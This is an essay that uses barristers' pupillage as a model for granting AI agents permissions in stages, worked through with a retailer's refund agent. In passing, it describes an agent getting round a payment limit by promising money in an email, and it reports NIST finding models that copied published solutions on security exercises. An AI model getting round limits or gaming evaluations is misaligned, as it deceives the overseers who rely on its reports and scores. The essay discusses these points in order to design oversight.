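# Pupillage as a model for granting permissions to AI agents in stages

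## How pupillage stages a barrister's permission to practise

Pupillage is the final stage of training for barristers in England and Wales. It normally lasts twelve months, during which the trainee, called a pupil, works alongside a practising barrister, called the pupil supervisor. In the first six months or so, the pupil watches, researches and drafts. In the second six months, the pupil may take clients and speak for them in court. At the end of each half, the supervisor must certify in writing that the pupil has reached the required standard. The regulator cannot issue the certificate needed for the next step until the supervisor has done so.

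Anyone who puts an AI agent to work faces similar decisions. If an agent drafts replies to customers, somebody has to decide when it may also send them and, later, when it may pay out money. Pupillage is an attractive model for those decisions because its rules are public and barristers have trained under some version of them for generations. How well it fits depends on the details, beginning with what a barrister may do that other people may not.

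### Barristers and the right of audience

A barrister is a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court and advising on disputes. Barristers are collectively called the Bar, and the Bar Standards Board regulates them. Most are self-employed and share offices, called chambers, with other barristers. Much of their work comes from solicitors, the lawyers most people meet first, who "instruct" them on a client's behalf. Other barristers are salaried, for instance as prosecutors or government lawyers. When the Board published its *Review of Pupillage* in 2010, about 15,000 barristers were in practice, just over 12,000 of them in chambers.

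A right of audience is the legal right to appear before a court and speak for a client. For most of the Bar's history, students gained this right when they were "called" to the Bar by one of the Inns of Court, the four London societies to which barristers belong. Judges accepted that call as sufficient. In the nineteenth century many young barristers also paid an older one to teach them, eventually at a standard fee of 100 guineas for a year, but this was optional. Twelve months of pupillage became compulsory only in 1959. The 2010 review's working group held more than 50 meetings and met no one who wanted to drop the requirement. Its members saw no other effective way for new barristers to learn how to deal with clients, colleagues and courts. This is largely the judgement of insiders and deserves some weight, but it does not show that pupillage produces better barristers than another scheme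 would.

The right of audience now rests on the Legal Services Act 2007, which reserves six activities to authorised people: exercising a right of audience, conducting litigation, preparing certain legal documents (chiefly those that transfer land), probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. The Bar Standards Board authorises a barrister by issuing a practising certificate. The Board's *Guidance on Practising Certificates for Pupils and Newly Qualified Barristers* explains that carrying on a reserved activity without authority is a criminal offence under the Act, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The Act restricts these particular actions and leaves legal knowledge and most legal work, including ordinary legal advice, unrestricted.

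The threat of prison for a trainee who speaks in court too early makes more sense from the client's point of view, though it may seem harsh. Someone on trial, or fighting over a home or a child, usually cannot tell beforehand whether an advocate is competent, and an appeal repairs only some of the damage. The court also relies on what advocates tell it. Checking advocates before they appear in court therefore protects both the client and the court better than handling complaints afterwards.

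Appearing in court without a practising certificate became a crime on 1 January 2010. Pupils had not held certificates until then, according to *Important information pupil barristers and pupil supervisors*, a notice published at the time in the magazine *Counsel*. The regulator therefore had to start issuing certificates to pupils in their second six months.

### The non-practising period

Before pupillage begins, a pupil has completed academic legal training and a vocational course, and an Inn has normally called them to the Bar. They have also competed for a place. Only 41% of UK students obtain a pupillage within five years of enrolling on the vocational course, according to the Bar Standards Board's *Fewer than half of UK Bar students gain pupillage*, published in autumn 2026. The sign-offs that follow therefore apply to a group that universities, course providers and chambers have already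 screened.

A pupil trains with a training organisation, which is a set of chambers or an employer that the Board has authorised to take pupils. The pupillage must be on the Board's register, with a named supervisor, before the work starts. Time served before registration does not normally count.

During this first part, which normally lasts six months, the pupil may not accept instructions from clients or supply legal services as a barrister. The Bar Standards Board's *Bar Qualification Manual* allows one exception, the noting brief, which is an instruction to attend a hearing and take a note of it. The pupil needs permission from the supervisor or, in the supervisor's absence, the head of chambers. The exception is also in rule S11 of the Board's Handbook, the main rulebook for barristers. It is a modest exception because the pupil has no power over what happens at the hearing.

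The pupil spends the rest of the time watching the supervisor and other barristers in court, researching points of law, and drafting. Much of this is real work on live cases. A supervisor can correct a pupil's draft opinion and use it, but the client is getting the supervisor's advice, and the supervisor decides what to send out.

A pupil in the non-practising period may still volunteer at a law centre or with Citizens Advice, a charity that advises the public, and may give people legal help there, provided the help involves no reserved activity. The pupil may not use the title of barrister, or even pupil barrister, while giving it. So the same person can hold different permissions in different roles on the same day.

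During the non-practising period, pupils take one compulsory course in advocacy, the skill of presenting a case in court. The Board asks for at least 12 hours of practical teaching, according to Middle Temple's *Pupils' Courses*. Middle Temple, one of the four Inns, runs workshops, lectures and court visits over two full working weeks. The Inner Temple, another Inn, runs evening sessions, a residential weekend and mock trials at the Royal Courts of Justice or the Old Bailey. A pupil who does not complete the course satisfactorily cannot finish the non-practising period, though the training organisation can extend that period.

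The Board recently tightened the arrangements for this course, and pupils who started on or after 1 September 2024 must take it with a provider the Board has approved. The content differs little from before, and the aim, according to the Bar Standards Board's *Upcoming changes to pupillage courses*, is for pupils to reach the same standard whichever course they attend. The course matters to the comparison because people outside the training organisation see the pupil perform. However, the Board leaves it to the supervisor to decide whether the pupil has shown enough competence to apply for the first certificate.

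A second compulsory course, in negotiation, is planned. The Bar Standards Board announced that it would not start before September 2025. The Inns of Court College of Advocacy, which produces training materials for the Bar, expected it in 2025 in *Pupillage Training* and, more tentatively, in *Pupillage Negotiation Skills*. But an edition of the Board's manual that sets out the 2026 recruitment timetable still describes the course as not yet available. Until it starts, supervisors judge for themselves whether a pupil can negotiate well enough.

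### The first sign-off and the provisional certificate

At the end of the non-practising period, the supervisor fills in and signs a completion form. By signing, according to the Bar Standards Board's *Work-based Learning/Pupillage* note on this stage, the supervisor vouches that the pupil has completed the period satisfactorily and is competent to go on to the next one. The supervisor has seen the pupil's six months of work, but judging the pupil competent for the next period means predicting how they will do a kind of work they have not yet done for a client, so the evidence for that judgement is bound to be thinner.

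Pupils must serve the six months and also meet the standard, which the Board defines in a list of competences called the Professional Statement. The supervisor must not sign if the pupil has not met that standard. The Board also tells supervisors that they should not sign if they have any concerns about the pupil's competence.

A pupil who is refused has no right to a second attempt. The training organisation may offer extra or remedial work, and may extend the period, but it does not have to do either. The pupil can move to another organisation, and the first must then hand over its training records so that the second can plan what remains. The new organisation will also need the Board to waive its rule that every pupillage must be advertised. Places are so scarce that a refusal will end some pupils' careers at the Bar, and a supervisor who has worked beside someone for half a year will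 know this and feel pressure to sign. The Board responds by expecting regular, documented appraisals, so that a refusal does not surprise the pupil. It also classes unjustified threats to withhold a signature as unacceptable conduct by a supervisor.

Even after the supervisor signs the form, the pupil cannot appear in court until the Bar Standards Board issues a provisional practising certificate, which lifts the statutory bar. The pupil sends the form to the Board, whose staff check that the pupil has completed the non-practising period and registered a practising one. They allow themselves up to ten working days to process it. The Board asks supervisors to warn their clerks, the staff who manage barristers' diaries, against booking a pupil for a hearing too soon. To shorten the wait, it also accepts forms up to a week before the non-practising period ends.

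The certificate authorises a pupil to practise only while the pupil has permission from the people providing the training. The Board's documents are not quite consistent about who gives this permission. One part of the manual says the training organisation, and another says the supervisor or the head of chambers. Either way, to address a judge, a pupil needs the supervisor to have certified the first period, a certificate from the regulator that is still in force, and the organisation's agreement to the appearance. The supervisor knows the pupil's work best but cannot authorise the pupil alone, and the regulator has hardly seen that work. Loose comparisons with AI tend to reduce these three requirements to one, the supervisor's approval.

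Even with a provisional certificate, a pupil who intends to take cases in the Youth Court, which tries children and teenagers, must first register that intention with the Board and declare that they have the particular skills the work needs. The Board introduced this step after a 2015 review found that the standard of advocacy there was uneven.

### The practising period and the second sign-off

In the practising period, which also normally lasts six months, the pupil may accept instructions, supply legal services and exercise rights of audience. Supervision continues, and so does assessment, because the pupil still needs a second sign-off, which has a condition that the first did not.

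That condition is an exam in professional ethics, which the Board sets and marks itself. Pupils have three hours to write short answers to twelve questions about situations from practice, and they may consult the Handbook. In one scenario from April 2026, a clerk pressed a barrister to accept a case that was beyond her experience. The expected answer was that she must refuse, regardless of the clerk's wishes or the fee. Two markers grade each answer blind, and a team leader decides where they differ. A pupil generally needs eight satisfactory answers to pass, and examiners review whole scripts near the borderline. A pupil with three answers graded "unacceptable" fails, however good the other nine are.

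Most pupils pass the exam. The Bar Standards Board's *Central Examinations Board Chair's Report* (2026) records that 490 of 536 candidates passed in January 2026 and 92 of 106 in April, with an average pass rate of 85.4% over the fourteen sittings since 2022. There were still 60 failures across the January and April sittings, among people whom chambers and employers had picked from a crowded field. The exam seems to detect weaknesses that selection and daily supervision had not yet corrected.

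Pupils may not sit the exam until they have done three months of pupillage, so that they have had a chance to discuss real ethical problems with their supervisors, but they can start representing clients before they pass it. A pupil could fail in April and keep appearing in court while waiting for the July sitting, as long as the training organisation still allowed it. The Bar Standards Board addresses the concern this raises on its page about the exam, saying that these pupils are still in training and under supervision. That position is coherent, but it relies heavily on the supervision, which for some months takes the place of a test the pupil has not passed.

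The supervisor's second form confirms that the pupil has met the competences in the Professional Statement. As before, the supervisor must refuse to confirm competences the pupil has not met, and the pupil has no right to remedial training. Once the Board has processed the form, the pupil can apply for a full practising certificate. As of December 2026, the provisional certificate stays valid for 30 days after the registered end of the practising period, according to the Bar Standards Board's *Pupillage forms*. The limit dates from September 2013. Earlier certificates ran to 31 March of the following year, as *Counsel* reported when the rule changed, so they could remain valid for months after the pupillage ended.

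A pupil who has no full certificate when the 30 days end loses the right of audience, however good they are. The Bar Standards Board's *Work-based Learning/Pupillage* note on the practising period advises a pupil who sent in the form two months ago and has heard nothing to stop all reserved work and get in touch immediately. The Board says pupils regularly apply late and face disciplinary action for it. If a training organisation extends the practising period, the Board can extend the provisional certificate to match, but it has to be told about the extension.

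A full certificate allows a barrister to practise without a pupil supervisor, but chambers have no duty to keep a pupil on. Some ask new barristers to serve a further probation, which people at the Bar call a "third six". The Board does not recognise the term or count the time. Chambers can therefore keep a barrister on probation after the regulator considers them fully qualified.

These rules have been stable through 2025 and 2026. The main procedural change came on 1 September 2026, when the Bar Standards Board (2026) moved registration of new pupillages to an online portal but left both sign-off processes unchanged. Larger changes may follow. Legal Futures' *Six out of 10 British Bar students do not secure a pupillage* (2026) reported in October that figures on access to pupillage had prompted the Board to launch a review, and the Board has said it will consider whether the current training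 system is fit for purpose.

### AI agents and their permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The tools might let it search a database, send an email, change a booking or move money. Its permissions are what it is technically able and formally allowed to do. An agent can be able to do something it is not allowed to do, for example when it holds working credentials for a payment system but its instructions forbid it to pay anyone.

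An agent that handles 2,000 refund cases a week for an online retailer could work at one of three levels of permission. At the first, it would only read each customer's order and complaint. At the second, it would also draft a decision for a member of staff to correct, much as a pupil drafts an opinion for a supervisor. At the third, it would write to the customer and pay the refund itself, so its mistakes, like those of a pupil speaking in court, would affect other people before anyone had checked them. The retailer has a means of control that the Bar lacks, because it can make payment impossible by not connecting the agent to the payment system. Only the law and good sense stop a pupil in the first six months from addressing a judge.

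Someone at the retailer has to decide when the agent moves from one of these arrangements to the next, on what evidence, and with whose agreement. The question is how far the rules for pupils can guide that person, and whether those rules still help when the agent's supervisor is another AI system.

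## Dividing an AI agent's permissions into stages

The two halves of pupillage differ in whether the pupil's work can affect a client or a court before a qualified barrister has checked it, not in how difficult the work is. In the first six months, a pupil may research an obscure point of tax law or draft an opinion on a claim worth millions of pounds, because the supervisor decides what leaves chambers. But the pupil may not ask a judge to move a hearing date, even if the request would take only five minutes.

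That is a sensible place to draw the line, because a supervisor can correct a mistake in a draft with some extra work, whereas a concession to a judge counts as soon as the pupil makes it. Difficulty is also a poor guide to which permissions an AI agent should have. Deciding whether a retailer owes a customer money for a washing machine that failed after fourteen months may take careful reading of the warranty and the law, but an agent can attempt it safely if a person reads the answer before anyone acts on it. Sending £400 to a bank account takes one simple command, but a mistake can take effect before anyone catches it.

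### Four stages

The refund agent could read, draft, or write and pay by itself. Software also allows a step between drafting and paying, in which the agent prepares a payment in full and the payment system holds it until a person releases it. A courtroom has no such step. A supervisor cannot approve each sentence before a pupil speaks it, so the pupil has to manage alone during the hearing. The Bar Council's *Pupils* (2017), an ethics note that the barristers' representative body last reviewed in January 2025, quotes the regulator's advice that a practising pupil should consult the supervisor before taking on a case and that the supervisor should offer a discussion afterwards.

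With the extra step, an agent's permissions fall into four stages.

| Stage | What the agent can touch | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | It can read the records it needs. Its answers go only to a log. | Staff handle every case as before and compare the log with their own decisions. |
| Draft | It can also write replies and proposed decisions in a holding area. It has no tool for sending or paying. | Staff correct each draft, then send and pay from their own accounts. |
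| Act with approval | It can use the tools that send and pay, but the system holds every action. | A named person approves or rejects each action before it takes effect. |
| Act under monitoring | It can send and pay within set limits without waiting for anyone. | Staff watch alerts and samples of the work, take the cases outside the limits, and can stop the agent. |

The dividing line in pupillage corresponds to the step from approval to monitoring, since until then a person checks everything before it reaches a customer. The step from drafting to approval is also risky because it gives the agent a working connection to the payment system, and a fault in the mechanism that holds its payments could let one through without approval. The observe stage carries some risk too, because customer records are private and the agent should see only those its task requires.

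Staff who face hundreds of requests a day will want to approve them in batches. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes six levels of autonomy, from an AI system that only gives information to one that sets its own goals. He places batch approval at a higher level than approval of single actions. Someone who approves "today's 300 refunds" after reading a summary has not checked each refund. Batch approval therefore belongs in the approval stage only if the reviewer looks at every case. Otherwise the agent is in practice already acting under monitoring.

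### How the stages compare with levels of autonomy

Many schemes for grading agents start from how much the agent involves its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement" and names five levels after the user's role. It illustrates the levels with an agent asked to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

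At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or completes code. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the work, but the agent leads and the user may be unable to take direct control. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs consent. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

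These levels measure autonomy, which Feng and colleagues distinguish from agency, an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on its tools. Their example is an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. Similarly, if the refund agent at the draft stage works through a week's cases overnight while the office is empty, it is highly autonomous by their definition but cannot pay anyone. The four stages, by contrast, mostly restrict agency first and reduce human checking later, which suits a retailer whose main worry is what reaches the customer.

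The two scales also differ at their upper ends. Feng and colleagues' approver consents only to some actions, and they list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need consent. The approval stage avoids that problem because every outside action waits for approval, but this makes more work for staff. In the monitoring stage, staff have more control over the agent than Feng and colleagues' observer does, because they can take over a case or lower a limit without shutting everything down.

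Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow, simple task. So switching to a better model does not by itself give a retailer a reason to move its agent up a stage. Feng and colleagues also suggest that outside bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

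Reavis models his levels on the standard for self-driving cars and also draws on the rules for drones. Other designers borrow from the workplace, with levels that run from intern to principal or with a period of apprenticeship. No published scheme for AI agents appears to have used pupillage. The workplace comparisons convey that trust should grow gradually, but interns and apprentices, unlike pupils, have no common rule about which acts they may not perform. A pupil who breaks that rule can face a criminal penalty.

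### One permission or several

A pupil receives a single provisional certificate, which covers both small debt claims and High Court trials, though Youth Court work requires an extra registration. An agent's permissions could likewise have one stage for everything it does, or a separate stage for each skill.

The single certificate permits less in practice than on paper. The Bar Council gives the example of a criminal set that is asked for free advice on a company's contracts. A practising pupil there may not take the work if the supervisor cannot supervise it adequately, and a supervisor who cannot advise on an area should not give permission for it. The rule against working outside one's competence also applies, whether or not the work is paid. So the regulator grants a general permission, and people who know the pupil narrow it case by case. This depends on pupils and supervisors recognising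 the limits of their own competence.

Relying on an agent for the same judgement is risky because performance varies so much between tasks. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested three models on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. At their highest effort setting, and without the additional skills the paper was studying, all three passed between 91% and 93% of the tasks in AppWorld, but between 33% and 50% in EnterpriseOps-Gym and between 39% and 46% in τ³. The model that served as their teacher passed 97% in AppWorld and less than 60% in each of the other two.

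Part of that gap exists only because some benchmarks are harder than others, but the reason hardly matters to someone granting permissions. A retailer that gave an agent general permission after watching it do very well on one kind of case could overestimate its performance on the next kind by fifty percentage points. Human ability is uneven too, but a pupil who argues well in one court has usually shown general qualities, such as preparation and candour, that carry over to another. Success on one kind of case is much weaker evidence that a current model will succeed on another.

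This is a reason to grant permissions separately for each skill. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also assigns autonomy skill by skill, in tiers that closely resemble the four stages. But separate permissions are harder to administer. Reavis leaves the choice open because he fears that different levels for different capabilities could make his scheme unwieldy. Twenty skills at four stages would mean up to sixty decisions about moving up, each with its own evidence, and staff would struggle to remember what the agent may currently do. Permissions that look harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that may change a customer's bank details and pay small refunds can send money to a stranger.

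A few separate permissions are probably best, each with a boundary that software can check. A payment system can enforce "refunds up to £50" by reading the amount, but a limit of "straightforward complaints" would require somebody, or the agent itself, to judge first which complaints are straightforward.

### Time served and demonstrated competence

Pupils need both time and competence, but the Bar Standards Board can adjust the time. The pupillage section of its manual, *Part 4*, lets a training organisation request a longer or shorter non-practising period, for instance where an employer's pupils need a secondment to gain certain skills. The whole pupillage can last up to 24 months with the Board's approval.

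The calendar seems less relevant for an agent than for a pupil, but it still matters because some conditions arise only with time. At 2,000 cases a week, the refund agent makes more decisions in a month than a pupil could in years, so a retailer could gather plenty of evidence quickly. But four weeks in June contain no Christmas returns, and perhaps no product recall or organised fraud. A fixed period also stops impatient people from ending a stage early because of one impressive week. It makes sense to require a minimum number of cases in each category, a standard of performance on them, and enough weeks to include the busy or unusual periods that the retailer can foresee. Past cases can supply some of the missing evidence for seasons that have not yet come round.

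### Evidence from driver licensing

Every barrister goes through pupillage, so there is no comparison group to show whether granting permission in stages prevents harm. The best evidence from another field comes from graduated driver licensing. New drivers first drive with a supervisor, then alone with restrictions, such as a ban on late-night driving or a limit on passengers, and finally without restrictions. The middle stage resembles an agent's permission to act within narrow limits.

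*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviews 34 studies. These covered 21 programmes, most of them in the United States, and included analyses of more than 40 US states. The reviewers compared crash rates before and after each programme began and, where they could, subtracted the change among older drivers in the same place. In one case, crashes among 16-year-olds fell 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. Crashes among drivers aged 25 and over fell 13% over the same period, so the reviewers credited the programme with the remaining 21 percentage points.

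After this adjustment, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 11% in the first year and 15.5% in later years. (The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, but its detailed results do not.) Crashes that injured or killed someone fell by a median of 21% in the later years, with a range from 2% to 46%. These reductions are worthwhile, and researchers found them in nearly all the places they examined.

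Some of the fall in crashes came from fewer teenagers holding licences rather than from safer driving. Where a study reported crashes both per head of population and per licensed driver, the fall per licensed driver was always smaller. Similarly, an agent might make fewer errors merely because it handled fewer cases. A retailer that wants to know whether the stages have improved the agent's work would need to count errors per case. Russell and colleagues had only observational studies, so economic conditions or changes in policing may also account for part of the fall in crashes. They also could not separate the effect of the middle stage from that of the longer learner period that usually came with it.

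The evidence is too weak to choose between fixed time and earned progress. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, pooled results from 14 studies. Crash rates among 16-year-olds were 40% lower under programmes with a twelve-month learner period, and 21% lower under programmes that made progress depend on a clean driving record. The difference may not be due to the fixed period, because the programmes differed in many ways at once. For example, crash rates fell by 24% under programmes that allowed one teenage passenger and by 14% under those that allowed none, though the extra passenger is unlikely to have made anyone safer. NHTSA concluded that it mostly could not separate the effect of one rule from the others.

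Restrictions can also move harm elsewhere. Researchers writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2011 associated the US programmes with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers but 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, according to the medical news site MDedge. Most states applied the restrictions only to new drivers under 18. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that some experts have suggested that teenagers are waiting until they turn 18 to avoid them. The reason for the increase remains uncertain, but staff at a retailer could easily avoid an agent's restrictions too. If the approval queue is slow, someone may lend the agent a personal login or move the work to a tool that has no stages.

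The comparison with drivers is also weak because a teenager gains skill by driving, while an agent does not necessarily improve by handling refunds unless someone uses the results to change its instructions, its memory or the model. A restricted middle stage therefore limits the damage an agent can do and lets people collect evidence about it, but the retailer should not assume that the agent is learning during that stage.

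### Preventing an action and punishing it

The restrictions on pupils depend largely on obedience, since a pupil without a certificate can still walk into a courtroom and start speaking. Legal Futures' *Barrister suspended for High Court advocacy before and during pupillage* describes a disciplinary tribunal's ruling on a man who did so several times. Thomas Connelly reported for the website Legal Cheek that he had appeared in court three times in late 2016, before his pupillage began, in a dispute about a dead man's estate. In January 2017, during the first period of his pupillage, he appeared in the High Court again. According to the regulator, he had told neither his supervisor nor his chambers. He told the regulator that he had acted unpaid, as a lay helper, but its investigators found a series of payments of £200 or £300.

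He admitted five of the six charges and denied the sixth, which concerned honesty and integrity, but the tribunal upheld that one too. It suspended him for six months because it thought disbarring him so early in his career would be inappropriate. The full ruling became public in August 2018, about nineteen months after the last of these hearings. The supervisor could not have stopped an appearance that nobody had mentioned, and the discipline came far too late to protect the client or the court, though it may deter other pupils.

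A retailer can do better by withholding the digital key that an agent needs to use the payment system, or by issuing one that works only for refunds of up to £50. Reavis argues that limits on autonomy must be "technically enforced, not just policy-documented". He estimates, from surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations using agents have no such enforcement. An agent that has a full-access key and an instruction not to pay more than £50 is in much the same position as the pupil outside the courtroom.

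But locks have limits too. Software can check the amount of a refund but not whether the customer deserves it, whereas a rule such as "do not act beyond your competence" covers situations that nobody listed in advance. An agent may also reach a forbidden result by permitted means. If it can send emails but not make large payments, it could promise a customer £200 and leave the retailer to honour the promise or break it. An agent should therefore be allowed to announce an action only if it is allowed to take that action.

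### The refund agent's permissions

The retailer can now sort the refund agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily somebody could undo it. Reavis similarly argues that the same level of autonomy is much more dangerous with financial transactions than with low-stakes actions that are easy to reverse. Suppose that, of the 2,000 cases a week, 1,600 concern refunds of up to £50, 380 concern larger refunds, and 20 involve deciding whether to close an account for suspected fraud. These cases call for three groups of permissions.

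- **Reading orders and drafting replies.** This covers all 2,000 cases. Staff can correct an error before a customer sees it.
- **Refunds of up to £50.** The retailer may never recover a mistaken payment, since chasing a customer for £30 would cost more than £30. The loss is small, though, and the retailer can put right a mistaken refusal by paying later.
- **Larger refunds and account closures.** A wrong payment here could cost hundreds of pounds. The retailer can reopen an account, but by then it has treated an honest customer as a cheat, and may have lost them.

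The £50 limit should apply to each order, not each payment, or the agent could exceed it by making two refunds of £45 on the same order. It also does not limit the total. If a fault made the agent pay £50 in all 1,600 cases, the retailer would pay out £80,000 in a week. If the usual refund in this group is £25, the normal weekly total is £40,000, or a little under £6,000 a day. A daily ceiling of £8,000 would leave room for ordinary variation and stop a malfunctioning agent within a day.

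In all three groups, the agent would first observe and then draft. If a member of staff needs two minutes to check and send each draft, 2,000 cases take about 67 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. Approving 1,600 small refunds at a minute each would still take 27 hours. The main reason to move small refunds on to monitoring is to free those hours for the 400 cases where a mistake does more harm. Larger refunds could move up to approval and stay there. Possible account closures can stay at the draft stage however well the agent performs, because there are only 20 a week and letting the agent carry them out would save little staff time.

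## What an agent must show before it is signed off

The retailer hopes to move small refunds from drafting to approval and eventually to monitoring, so somebody has to decide what the agent must show first. The Bar had to make the same decision about pupils, and in 2019 it changed what they must show.

### From checklists to competences

Supervisors used to work from checklists of the documents and procedures that a barrister in a given field might encounter. They completed and signed one at the end of each half of pupillage. Since September 2019, training organisations have had to judge pupils against the competences in the Professional Statement, each of which has a threshold standard. The Bar Standards Board acknowledges in its manual that, under the checklists, it had specified which compulsory courses a pupil must finish before getting a provisional certificate, but never what standard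 the pupil must reach.

Eight chambers and four employers tried the new approach early, with the pupils who started in 2017 and 2018. They reported that the checklists focused on which tasks a pupil had done rather than how competent the pupil was. Some also found the lists too long and partly out of date. Pupils had ticked off the checklist items themselves, but the competences required supervisors to assess pupils actively. Because the competences cover behaviour as well as legal skill, they also helped supervisors raise problems that the checklists had not addressed.

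Some pupils in the trial could not tell when they had done enough to reach the threshold, and some thought they were spending too long matching every case to a competence. A few participants still found the old checklists useful for planning a suitable range of work for pupils. All of this feedback came from organisations that adopted the system early, and it does not show that the pupils became better barristers. But the objection to checklists is convincing without such evidence, because a pupil could complete every item on a list and do most of them badly.

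"The agent has handled 5,000 refunds" would be a checklist entry. To judge competence, the retailer must define a correct refund before counting. A refund is correct if the agent makes the right decision under the retailer's policy, gets the amount right, and replies truthfully to the customer. A numerical threshold would spare staff the uncertainty that troubled the pupils. A checklist is still useful for coverage. A sample of only late deliveries provides no evidence about damaged goods, so the retailer needs a list of the kinds of case the sample must include.

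### Experience gained elsewhere

Most models come with published benchmark scores, and a retailer may be tempted to count these as experience. In the High Court case *Ekperigin v Bar Standards Board* (2019), a lawyer similarly argued that work he had done outside pupillage should let him skip the non-practising period.

He had finished the vocational course in 2011 and made about 100 applications for pupillage over six years, which led to two first-round interviews. The regulator had already cut each half of his pupillage from six months to four. From March 2017 he worked for a legal service that several local councils shared. He ran between 40 and 60 cases at a time, most of them claims to recover homes from tenants who owed rent, and by that August he had conducted 24 hearings on his own. His employer rated him satisfactory under every heading on its review forms. A senior colleague wrote,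 evidently as praise, that he worked "with limited supervision".

The judge, Mr Justice Holman, accepted that the man's performance was entirely satisfactory but said that performance was not the issue. The non-practising period is about "constant close proximity" to a supervisor, through which a pupil absorbs, by what Holman called a form of osmosis, how barristers behave towards clients, courts and opponents. The regulator's panel had also explained that the regulator awards the provisional certificate on the basis of a supervisor's direct observation of the pupil, and that nothing the man had submitted could replace this. Holman found no fault with that reason, and the man lost his appeal. Holman thought it a paradox that the same experience might have supported a shorter practising period, when pupils often run their own cases.

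The argument from osmosis seems harsh on someone with experience of 24 hearings, and it hardly applies to an AI agent, which does not learn just by being present. The argument from direct observation applies much better. A benchmark score resembles the employer's review forms because both record that someone else, working elsewhere to a different standard, found the work satisfactory. The score does not show how the agent will apply this retailer's returns policy or use its payment system, and scores vary widely even between benchmarks.

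A score can also overstate the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, examined how models had solved a set of 40 security exercises. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution published online in three instances, and an older OpenAI model had done so in one. These instances were few, but a reader could not have detected them from the final scores. NIST argues that any solution violating the evaluator's intent is a problem for measurement, whatever the model intended.

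Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting weak models with little effort, much as examinations reduce the number of candidates before pupillage begins. A good score could justify a place at the observe stage, but permission to make payments to customers should depend on work that the retailer's own staff have seen.

### A rule for promotion

Weber and Taneja, who assign autonomy skill by skill in their Digital Apprentice scheme, also propose a precise rule for moving an agent up a tier. The agent starts by observing records of people at work and produces nothing. In the next tier, the sandbox, it writes drafts and a supervisor reviews every one. It then produces work intended for use, but a person must approve each item before it has any outside effect. In the top tier it carries out the skill alone under continuous monitoring, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

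Moving from observation to the sandbox requires only a person's authorisation. For every later move, the scheme divides the agent's outputs into successive windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate in each, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent can move up when it meets these conditions:

- **Improvement.** The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
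- **Few remaining corrections.** The latest rate is no higher than a fixed threshold.
- **Quality.** If the organisation has a validated way to score outputs, a set proportion of those in the latest window reach a minimum score.
- **Authorisation.** A person has explicitly approved the move, and the system has recorded it.

The system demotes a skill automatically, without waiting for a person, if the correction rate rises above a set level or the agent meets cases too different from those it knows. The agent must then meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. It is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion, because wrongly demoting an agent takes some staff time, while wrongly leaving it in place could cost customers money.

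The agent also learns from the corrections. The system stores each one and retrieves it when a similar request arrives, so a correction can affect the agent's work within hours without changing the underlying model. Once there are enough corrections, the organisation can use them to retrain the model.

Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One AI model wrote answers based on a professional's published material, and another scored them between 0 and 1 on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear and realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved relevant passages, and 0.957 when it first organised the material into explicit guidance on the professional's method and style. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and the score for realistic next steps was 0.770. A different technique, which combined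 several candidate answers, brought the average back to 0.957.

These figures come from one model judging another model's work before any person had checked that work. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals and present the pilot as an illustration. The pilot measured the quality of answers but did not promote or demote any agent, so the promotion rule is untested. They leave the window sizes and thresholds to whoever uses the scheme.

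### The rule applied to refunds

Suppose the retailer chooses windows of 50 outputs and a threshold of 2%. The refund agent drafts 200 small refunds, and staff correct 9 in the first window, then 6, 3 and 1 in the next three.

| Window | Corrections | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 50 | 18% |
| 2 | 6 of 50 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 of 50 | 2% |

The rate in the fourth window is well below that in the first and just meets the threshold. If the drafts also score well enough, the only remaining requirement is a person's authorisation. But one correction in 50 is weak evidence. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is about 9%, which means that an agent whose true correction rate was 9% would still produce a window with one correction or none about 5% of the time. Of 1,600 small refunds a week, 32 would need correcting at a rate of 2%, and 144 at 9%.

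Frequent checking makes an agent more likely to pass by luck. At 1,600 cases a week, the agent completes 32 windows, and the system could test the conditions after each one. An agent whose correction rate stayed at 9% would still pass both tests of that rate in one or two windows a week. The person who authorises the move could refuse, but only by looking at more than the latest window.

An agent that needs no corrections from the start can meet the improvement condition only by getting worse and then recovering, because its number of corrections cannot fall below zero. The condition makes some sense for an apprentice that is supposed to learn from one professional's corrections, but the retailer cares whether refunds are right. The Bar's threshold does not require pupils to improve. The retailer could drop the condition and rely on a stricter test of the error rate.

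The correction rate also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a refund to the wrong customer. Two agents could both have a rate of 2%, one because staff dislike its greetings and the other because it misreads amounts. It would be better to record errors in the decision, the amount or the facts separately from corrections to style, and to base promotion on those errors.

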